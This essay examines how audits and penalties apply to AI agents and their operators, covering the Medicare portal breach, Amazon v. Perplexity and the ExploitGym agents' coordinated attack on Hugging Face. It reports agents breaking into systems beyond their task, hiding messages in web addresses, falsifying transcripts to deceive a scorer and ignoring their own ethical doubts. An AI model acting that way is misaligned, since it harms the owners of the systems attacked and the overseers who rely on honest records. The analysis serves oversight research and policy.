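If a sample in June had produced one more example, staff might well have dismissed it, as they did the sighting in May. Sampling would have been more useful for measuring how often the behaviour occurred, because a rate that rises every week is harder to dismiss than one agent's strange message. When OpenAI later reread the records of a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, it found that agents had probed their surroundings and sent one another unauthorised messages more often as the run went on. Regular random samples of the same size could have revealed that trend at the time, if the behaviour was common enough.

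OpenAI calls the cases of secret collaboration during training "rare", and finding rare behaviour takes tens of thousands of sessions and software to read them.

The software would also have had to recognise messages that agents hid in web addresses. In OpenAI's illustration, an agent requests a page on the company's own website, and the address contains the answer to question 12 and a plea for the answer to question 19. Other agents read it in a shared list of addresses. An auditor who doesn't know the trick would see only an agent trying to open a web page. OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to catch such behaviour "using the hindsight of our investigation", so the monitor it had in May would presumably have missed more.

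An auditor could have made up for some of this by choosing sessions well. The test behind the attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. OpenAI could have listed the unsolved tasks before the test began and read more of the sessions in which agents worked on them. The UK AI Security Institute's agents also went outside their permitted limits in runs where a faulty prompt suggested that the task had no permitted solution, so it seems sensible for any operator to audit sessions in which an agent is stuck.

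An audit could have caught the hack only if its sample included the test runs. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi quotes the journalist Harry Booth as saying that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI didn't monitor by default. Even a very large sample would have missed the hack if OpenAI's auditors had drawn it only from the monitored systems.

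Finally, someone has to read the sample in time. A sample from late May or June would have left weeks to act. But the agents broke into Hugging Face only three days after they rebuilt their message board on 8 July, so a weekly audit of that period could easily have come too late. According to The Western Journal's *Tech Giant Details How Its AI Went Haywire*, OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since added would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is hard to test from outside, because OpenAI made it after studying the attack. Even if it is right, the alert would have helped only if the people who received it had the authority to stop the tests.

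## Penalties for the operator: an Australian Medicare portal and Amazon's suit against Perplexity

An agent has no money and no standing in court, so any fine or award of damages must fall on a person or a company. That could be the agent's operator, its builder or the user who set the task. OpenAI was all three when one of its agents broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. In Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, the builder and the users were different parties, and American courts have disagreed about which of them accessed Amazon's systems.

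### 88 days at the Medicare portal

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal, where researchers look up aggregate figures.

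When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The agent opens non-public files |
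| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during its review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The government announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

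The portal stayed online for 88 days after the violation. Detection took up to 54 of those days, at least 29 more passed before OpenAI sent its email, and Services Australia took the last five. OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 a.m. to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

Officials rated the violation "low" in impact, and a briefing for the responsible minister said it had no regulatory implications. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the government started a forensic investigation, and by October it was considering whether the hack had broken Australian law.

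The Australian government shared some of the blame for the delay in detecting the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it. OpenAI extended its search for other breaches back to November 2025 and promised more monitoring during training.

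The notification delay drew the sharpest criticism, and OpenAI had the least excuse for it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He conceded that this was "not good enough", and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is better to inform "even with partial information". The government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

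KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon cited a faster notice as evidence of progress. He said real-time monitoring had let OpenAI alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. But that hack had gone undetected since June, longer than the Medicare breach.

By the end of November, OpenAI had apologised publicly and been questioned hard by parliamentarians, and it faced the prospect of new laws. No fine or criminal charge had been reported.

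### Whose permission counts

Amazon's case concerns an agent that did what its user wanted. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant, which a shopper can ask to find a product on Amazon and buy it through her account. Amazon objected that the Assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and that Amazon's terms of service barred such access. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon blocked Comet, Perplexity released an update that got around the block, and Amazon sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop. Amazon sued in November 2025.

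The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. Amazon argued that Comet needed Amazon's permission to enter a customer's account, as well as the customer's. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that this argument would probably succeed. According to Courthouse News, she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". She issued a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the full case. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, required it to destroy the data it had obtained.

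PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* quotes Chesney as saying at the hearing that she felt "kind of stuck" with a statute broad enough to cover people doing something beneficial. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused her order on or before the day it was due to take effect. The ban therefore apparently never applied.

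On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw the injunction out. It didn't decide whether the user's permission was enough, because it found that Amazon had probably sued the wrong party. Its reasoning, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains, depends on how the Assistant works:

1. The browser on the shopper's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
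2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on what to do next on the page.
4. The shopper's browser carries them out.

Under the CFAA, accessing a computer means entering it, and only the shopper's computer communicated with Amazon's. The judges also held that the statute covers access by a person and that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool, so the shopper had used it to access Amazon. They added that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, partly because a ruling for Amazon might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

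The result makes liability depend on the route the data takes. The law firm WSGR advises companies that operate agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. Doing so would change a company's legal risk but not who decides what the agent does. A software trade association supporting Amazon's request for a rehearing raised a related objection, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). It argued that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and left "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent. The objection has some merit, but the judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" and the facts before them. They left open whether greater control over an agent could make its developer responsible.

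The ruling could also move the risk to users. In a comment included in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the blog's host, Eric Goldman, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against shoppers. If the refund shop's agent runs on the shop's own computer and enters a supplier's website against the supplier's rules, a court following the Ninth Circuit might well find that the shop, not the agent's developer, had accessed the site.

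The court refused on 10 September to reconsider, and Amazon returned to the trial court with an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. According to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, the judge dismissed parts of the complaint on 1 December but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, though Amazon still has to prove them.

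### What each kind of law requires

Computer-misuse law fits agents badly because it requires intent. A claimant under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access similarly requires that a person intend to get the data and know that the access is unauthorised. Perplexity's defence about the shopper's computer would probably not help OpenAI in the Medicare case, because OpenAI ran the agent itself, with no outside user. But OpenAI could say that its staff asked for research on medical spending and never meant the agent to break in. If an agent can't legally have intent and the people running it didn't intend the break-in, a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent. This defence would weaken if the company learned that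 its agents were breaking into websites and kept running them without better controls.

To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that the operator owed it a duty of care, fell short of reasonable care and caused damage, but doesn't have to show intent. One classic test, from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a filter on outgoing mail would cost the refund shop $3,000 a year and prevent an average of two leaks a year, each costing customers $4,000. By skipping the filter, the shop saves $3,000 and causes $8,000 of harm, so a court could well find it careless. A record of regular audits would help the shop show reasonable care, provided it acted on the findings. Damage is usually harder to prove. Services Australia lost staff time and the use of a portal, but it would struggle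 to put a price on someone reading parts of its program files.

Under contract law, a party that breaks its promise is usually liable regardless of the reason. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon's customers have agreed to those terms, so any contract claim would be against them first, and Amazon would have no such claim against someone who hasn't agreed to them. An operator can also pass part of its loss to the agent's developer by contract, if the developer agrees.

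Data protection law covers the office agent's six needless lookups better than it covers the Medicare hack. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may use personal data only for specified purposes and is responsible for what its systems do with it. Opening six customers' records without a reason could breach that rule even if nobody intended it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Medicare agent reached aggregate statistics and program files, which on the evidence so far contained no personal data.

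### Fines and investigations by regulators

Under the EU AI Act, providers, who develop AI systems or put their name on them, and deployers, who use them, can be fined for breaching their duties. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and a shop with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

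Most of these duties concern high-risk systems, so, like the logging duties, they take effect in December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, authorities can't use them to fine an operator for an agent's poor records. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and the European Commission has been able to fine them up to €15 million or 3% of turnover since 2 August 2026.

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation had been under way for weeks. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It generally can't fine a company for a first offence of that kind, but it can obtain an order governing the company's conduct and seek penalties if the company breaks it. An order could, for instance, require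 a developer to keep certain logs and submit to outside audits for years. California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI over its agents' conduct, so a state court may rule before federal regulators do.

### Penalties without a court

Amazon acted against a different agent without waiting for a judgment. In September, it asked Meta to stop its new assistant, Muse, from shopping on Amazon. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on a Sunday evening. Customers who tried to use it saw a message saying an unauthorised AI agent had violated Amazon's terms. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords.

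Withdrawing access is quick, and Amazon didn't have to prove intent or loss. But Perplexity had got around a similar block with a software update, so the method works only if the site can recognise the agent. Amazon is also an interested party. Perplexity says Amazon wants to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. A company that writes the rules for its site and judges violations can use safety as a reason to exclude a competitor.

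An operator can respond to violations by its own agent in milder steps. For the refund shop, the scale might look like this:

| What the audit finds | Response |
|---|---|
| One needless lookup, with no sign that the details went further | Delete the agent's copy and narrow its access |
| The same violation again within three months | Audit 50% of sessions instead of 5% |
| A customer's details in a reply to someone else | Suspend the agent, tell the customer and compensate her |
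| Missing or altered logs | Suspend the agent until the logging works |

The first response removes the means of repeating the violation, so it works however the agent or its supervisor interprets it. But the shop should use it sparingly, because an agent that can't open the brother's record can't complete some legitimate refunds.

A higher sampling rate helps the shop find further violations, but it costs money. If the shop runs 400 sessions a month and each takes ten minutes to read, raising the rate from 5% to 50% increases the reading time from about three hours a month to 33. Charging that time to the team that set up the agent gives the team a reason to fix the problem, while charging it to the audit department penalizes the auditors for finding violations.

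Suspending the agent makes sense when nobody yet understands what caused a violation, since the agent might repeat it in any session. The UK AI Security Institute similarly paused its riskiest cyber tests. A suspension can cost far more than a fine if the business depends on the agent, so the shop should decide beforehand who will answer refund requests while the agent is suspended.

Compensation is the only item on the scale that helps the customer whose details leaked. The amount should depend on her loss, and shouldn't be reduced because the shop had good intentions or admitted the leak promptly.

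### When penalties discourage looking

OpenAI's troubles over the Medicare portal began with an email it sent. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email. An operator that cared only about money might conclude that OpenAI should not have sent it.

Let *F* be the penalty if outsiders discover a violation, *q* the chance that they will, and *R* the penalty for a violation that the operator reports itself. Reporting is worthwhile if

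*R* < *q* × *F*

If the penalty is $1 million and outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering the violation, staying silent costs $50,000 on average. The operator will report only if reporting costs less than that, which means a discount of more than 95% on the penalty.

A reduced penalty of just under $50,000 for self-reporting hardly weakens deterrence, because an operator who kept quiet would expect to lose $50,000 anyway. In return for the discount, the victim learns about the breach and can fix the flaw that allowed it. A much larger discount would make violations cheaper than they were without it.

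Regulators may prefer to punish concealment more heavily. Suppose the penalty rises to $4 million when the operator knew about the violation and hid it, and a reported violation costs $100,000. Hiding a known violation now costs $200,000 on average, so an operator that has found one will report it. But an operator that never audits doesn't know about its violations, so it still faces only the ordinary $1 million penalty, or $50,000 on average. That is less than the $100,000 it would pay if it audited, found a violation and reported it. Unless audits save it money in some other way, the operator is better off not auditing.

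Computer-misuse law similarly tempts operators not to audit, because what they learn from an audit can later be used as evidence that they knew about violations. One way to counter this is to reduce the penalty for reported violations until operators are better off reporting than not knowing. Another is to require operators to keep logs and audit a minimum share of sessions, and to penalise those that don't.

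The penalty for a missing log has to be at least as high as the penalty for the violation the log might have revealed. Otherwise, an operator could reduce its penalty by deleting the log. Applying this rule to every gap would be harsh. The gap in OpenAI's audit log, for instance, came from a configuration mistake, with no sign that anyone was hiding anything. A reasonable rule would reserve the full penalty for gaps that the operator caused deliberately, hid or failed to fix, and treat promptly reported accidents more lightly. The EU AI Act allows for this distinction, since authorities setting a fine must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, how far the operator cooperated and whether it reported the infringement itself.

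Outside auditors address the problem more directly because they increase *q*, the chance of discovery. If they raised it from 5% to 30%, an operator that stayed ignorant of a violation would pay $300,000 on average at the ordinary penalty, and the $100,000 charge for a reported violation would become attractive. The auditors would need to choose the sessions themselves, since an operator could leave out the worst ones. They would also need some independence from the company that pays them.

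Victims can do part of this work. After OpenAI's email, Services Australia searched its own logs to check that the agent had done no more than the notice described. But a victim may have its own reasons to keep a breach quiet. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. A duty to report should therefore require notifying a public authority as well as the victim.

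There is also a serious case against leniency. A large company might budget for a small, predictable charge for reported violations and keep running an agent that it knows will commit more. Some companies would report only after a journalist called, then ask for credit for reporting. In the Medicare case, a discount for self-reporting would have rewarded a company that waited at least four weeks to tell the victim.

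These objections support attaching conditions to the discount more than they support abandoning it. An operator could qualify only if it reports the violation within a few days of discovering it, before outsiders find it, and fixes the cause. A second violation of the same kind would get a smaller discount or none. Short deadlines will produce some incomplete or mistaken reports, but an early, incomplete warning would have been more useful to Services Australia than a careful account a month later.

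The shop faces the same problem with its own staff. If it disciplines the clerk for every violation she reports, she will soon stop checking the log. It would do better to thank her for reporting the six lookups, correct the agent's access, and discipline only people who turn off the logging.

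## What a penalty means to an agent: the attack on Hugging Face

A fine can give an operator a reason to supervise its agent, but audits can deter the agent itself only if the prospect of a check changes what it does. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are a useful case because their records show they expected a check on their work and a penalty for cheating.

They were taking a cyber-security test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, that proves it succeeded. The instructions said that an agent using any other method would fail. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw, though nobody intended this.

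METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

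Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. METR used AI software to label the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined during the busiest hours. By these labels, 97 wanted access to the software that scored the test, or information about it, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

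Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One, quoted by OpenAI, called it "arguably unauthorized" and then reminded itself that the goal was to find a solution. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", but METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

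### What the investigators could and could not see

The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that agents wrote before acting. To check how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

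They couldn't query the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed scope excluded the agents' training and the later break-in at OpenAI's own research cluster. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the text.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The model had itself taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it summarised a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying but couldn't rule that out. The counts of agents' motives are therefore less reliable than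 the count of messages.

Claims about what the agents expected or wanted also rest largely on their written reasoning, which may leave out some of what influenced their actions.

### An expected check that led to tampering

Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents worked out how to produce the flags without carrying out the attacks. An agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks, because OpenAI's scoring software didn't check how the agent had obtained it and no sessions were audited. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read the transcript of every session and disqualify any agent that had cheated.

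This expectation changed their behaviour, but it didn't stop them from cheating. Many held back the flag and looked for ways to make it seem legitimate. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed clear interest in altering their own transcripts, or around half by looser criteria. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of commands, though as far as METR could tell, these falsifications were all small tests. The attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about the scorer. OpenAI reports that many agents continued the attack days after finding the correct flag, so the imagined audit probably made the incident worse.

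Becker's rule, which weighs the gain from a violation against the expected penalty, helps explain why. An agent with an impossible task would score nothing whether it gave up honestly or the scorer disqualified it for cheating. Cheating couldn't leave it worse off, so even a small chance of deceiving the scorer was worth pursuing.

The threat also stopped deterring agents once they thought they had already broken the rule, which economists would call a loss of marginal deterrence. Agents that had seen the flag called themselves "poisoned" because they assumed the scorer would disqualify them for that alone. Other agents then urged them to volunteer for experiments that could end their runs, arguing that they had nothing left to lose. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed, reasoning that its utility was "maybe already near zero".

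The incident had no control group of comparable agents working under a different threat, and METR didn't establish what most of the agents finally submitted. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid detection by people. The case is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a human auditor.

### OpenAI's automatic reviewer

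OpenAI already had software that might have stopped some of this, but it wasn't running in these tests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that works much like Claude Code's auto mode. A second model approves or refuses each action Codex attempts outside its sandbox.

In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In artificial test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of an overeager agent's harmful actions, such as weakening security or transferring data that the user hadn't meant to share.

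After the attack, OpenAI ran the reviewer on some of the agents' recorded sessions. It reports that, in preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged "most of the dangerous actions in each tested rollout" (a rollout is one agent's run). OpenAI doesn't give a percentage, so "most" could mean just over half or nearly all. It also doesn't give the number of sessions or a false alarm rate.

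This doesn't show that the reviewer would have prevented the attack, because the recorded sessions show only what agents did when no gate refused them. If each dangerous attempt has an independent 90% chance of being caught, an agent that tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Codex limits such retries by stopping a session after repeated refusals. But the reviewer sees only requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intent could do harm inside the sandbox or make a request that looks harmless, and that the reviewer doesn't protect against scheming.

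The result is more encouraging for audits. An auditor needs only one correct flag to send a session to a person, and the reviewer would have raised at least one in every session OpenAI tested. To judge whether this is practical, an operator would still need to know how many harmless sessions the reviewer flags.

### How an agent differs from a clerk

The refund shop's clerk and its office agent can commit the same violation, but they differ in ways that matter for an audit.

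| | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Income and reputation | Can lose both | Has no income and no career to protect |
| Memory of past sanctions | Remembers a reprimand | Usually starts a new session without it, unless the operator supplies it |
| Volume and speed | Opens perhaps dozens of records a day | Can open thousands before a weekly audit |
| Copies | Has colleagues who think differently | May run as many copies that make the same mistake |
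| Reasoning | Has to explain herself afterwards | Often leaves written reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading |
| Replay | Can't repeat Monday under other conditions | Can often restart from a saved point with one condition changed |
| Withdrawal of access | May involve notice and a disciplinary process | Can happen at once, for every copy |

The lack of income matters because a threat has to target something that affects the agent's choices. For the ExploitGym agents, that was the score, which they had been trained to pursue. The office agent may have nothing comparable to lose when it answers refund requests. Even a score can have little influence on an agent that works for others. METR found that agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

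Agents can learn from what happens to others if the information reaches them during the session. One ExploitGym agent volunteered for a risky experiment and never reported back. Others posted warnings not to repeat it, and METR saw that agents were much more cautious afterwards. Although this was an accident rather than a punishment, it suggests a way around the agents' lack of memory. In the hospital trial, employees could remember the warning email the next time they opened a record. The shop would have to put an equivalent warning in the agent's instructions at the start of every session, then measure whether it had any effect.

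Punishing one copy is pointless because the copies are similar. If the shop shuts down the session that opened six needless records, the next session will start with the same model and probably the same tendency. But a correction to the model or its instructions reaches every copy, whereas the shop would have to retrain each clerk separately.

Replaying sessions offers the best chance of finding out whether audits deter agents. OpenAI could restart a session just before the agent joined the attack, tell some copies that 5% of transcripts would be audited and others that all of them would be, and compare how many joined. METR couldn't have done this with the main model. OpenAI contained the danger by cutting off access to that model, including for outside investigators and, by its own account, its own researchers.

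### A threat in the instructions

People use the word "penalty" for several measures that affect an agent in different ways. The simplest is a warning in its instructions, such as "We audit 5% of sessions and shut down agents that break the rules." A language model chooses each action partly based on the text it has received, so the warning may make violations less likely during that session. It doesn't change the model, so it has no effect on sessions that don't include it.

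The ExploitGym agents received a threat of this kind and took it seriously, with the results described above. OpenAI's later tests suggest that telling an agent where its limits are might help more. OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the standing instructions and software that its products use. The instructions for Codex, for example, encourage it to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. With these changes, the agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and because it changed the instructions and the software together, the result doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

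Neither METR nor OpenAI reports an experiment that varied the audit rate or the fine stated to the agents. Their findings therefore don't show whether announcing a 50% audit rate would deter an agent more than announcing 5%, or whether a $10,000 fine would deter it more than a $10 fine. The shop could run a small test itself with fake customer records. The test would have to include requests that can't be completed within the permission limit, since an agent has the most to gain by exceeding the limit on those requests.

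### Removing permissions

Removing an agent's access takes away its means of committing a violation, but the agent may not see this as a penalty. When Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July, some agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. According to METR, one agent considered creating a new credential but decided to wait, another guessed that the server was overloaded, and a third posted on the message board that this route no longer worked. None of the three described the loss as a punishment or a reason to behave differently.

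Partial removal often fails for the same reason. OpenAI's repairs to its package server in early July delayed the agents only briefly. The agents treated the lost access as an obstacle to get around, whereas an employee might take it as a final warning.

Ending the sessions had a larger effect. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and activity on the message board fell sharply. All eleven agents that METR's software had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by then. But the board remained, and a later group of agents found it after 13 July and adopted at least one of the earlier group's methods. An operator that ends a session therefore also has to delete or isolate any notes that other agents can read.

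OpenAI eventually withdrew the whole model. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down every workload using the model's family, but six days later it shut down another version it had missed. The shop should keep a list of its agent's sessions, keys and stored notes so it doesn't have to compile one during an emergency.

### Retraining after a violation

Retraining can change how a model behaves in every later session. In reinforcement learning, a developer runs the model on many tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Giving violations low scores should make them less likely, even if the model never anticipates the penalty.

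OpenAI's evidence concerns training that rewarded the wrong behavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine to make the change, and OpenAI says cases like this were also rewarded. OpenAI thinks such rewards reinforced the probing that became more frequent during training. This is plausible, but its published figures show only the increase.

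A missed violation is therefore worse in training than in the shop, because the developer rewards it. Suppose that cheating on an impossible task scores 1 if nobody detects it and −*F* if somebody does, while an honest failure scores 0. If *d* is the chance of detection, cheating has a lower average score than honesty only if

*F* > 1/*d* − 1

With a 5% sampling rate and 80% sensitivity, *d* is 4%, so the penalty has to be more than 24 times the reward. If software with the same sensitivity reads every session, a penalty just over 0.25 times the reward is enough. This condition is close to Becker's for people, but it doesn't require the agent to know the audit rate or fear the penalty. The violation does have to happen often enough in training for the penalties to have an effect, and training on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

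Retraining on detected violations may also teach a model to conceal them.

Developers can reward honesty as well as punish cheating. OpenAI plans to give credit to models that correctly identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. In the example, if an honest report that the task is impossible scored 0.5 instead of 0, the penalty needed at a 4% detection rate would fall from 24 to 11.5. The developer would have to check that the task really was impossible, or models could earn the credit by giving up on difficult tasks. OpenAI also plans to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions after they find exposed credentials.

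OpenAI's August reports describe these plans but don't include results from the new training. METR has called for independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would reliably address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR examined neither question during its own six days at OpenAI.

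The shop usually can't retrain a model it rents, so it depends on the developer for any lasting change in the model's behaviour.

### Law-following agents and responsible principals

If threats do little to deter an agent, its designers might instead build it to obey the law. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed this in 2025 under the name law-following AI. They argue that agents should refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for tell them to, and that the law could impose duties on an agent without treating it as a person with rights. One of their concerns is that an agent designed only for loyalty would carry out an illegal order that a human employee may refuse for fear of punishment.

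Such a design would need agents to follow the rules as well as know them. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents recognised that they were outside their task and carried on. Developers would have to train agents to act on that recognition, with all the difficulties of retraining.

Applying the law can also be hard. Two courts disagreed in the Perplexity case, and an agent would have to settle such questions in seconds. If it refused whenever it was unsure, it would turn down much legitimate work. The proposal is most convincing for serious and fairly clear offences, such as breaking into another company's servers. It would do less for an ordinary permission limit, which is often stricter than the law. For example, the shop may forbid its agent to email customers after six in the evening even though no statute prohibits it.

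Noam Kolt, another legal scholar, draws on the economics and law of principals, the people or companies for whom an agent acts. Principals traditionally control human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these may work poorly for AI agents, which act quickly, at great scale and for reasons that can be hard to interpret. He recommends making agents' activities more visible and developing liability rules for the companies and people who build and use them.

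This puts the penalty on someone who can respond to it, as the rules on operators' liability are already meant to do. But an operator may not know how to prevent the violation. It may also have too little money to pay for the harm, in which case a larger penalty doesn't deter it any further, as the theory of audits predicts. OpenAI had plenty of money and direct control over its agents, yet its staff didn't recognise what the first messages meant.

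Governing an agent through its principal also depends on the agent knowing who its principal is. During the attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover those systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. An operator that will be liable for its agent's actions therefore needs a way to give approval that other agents and outsiders can't imitate, and an agent trained to accept only approval given that way.
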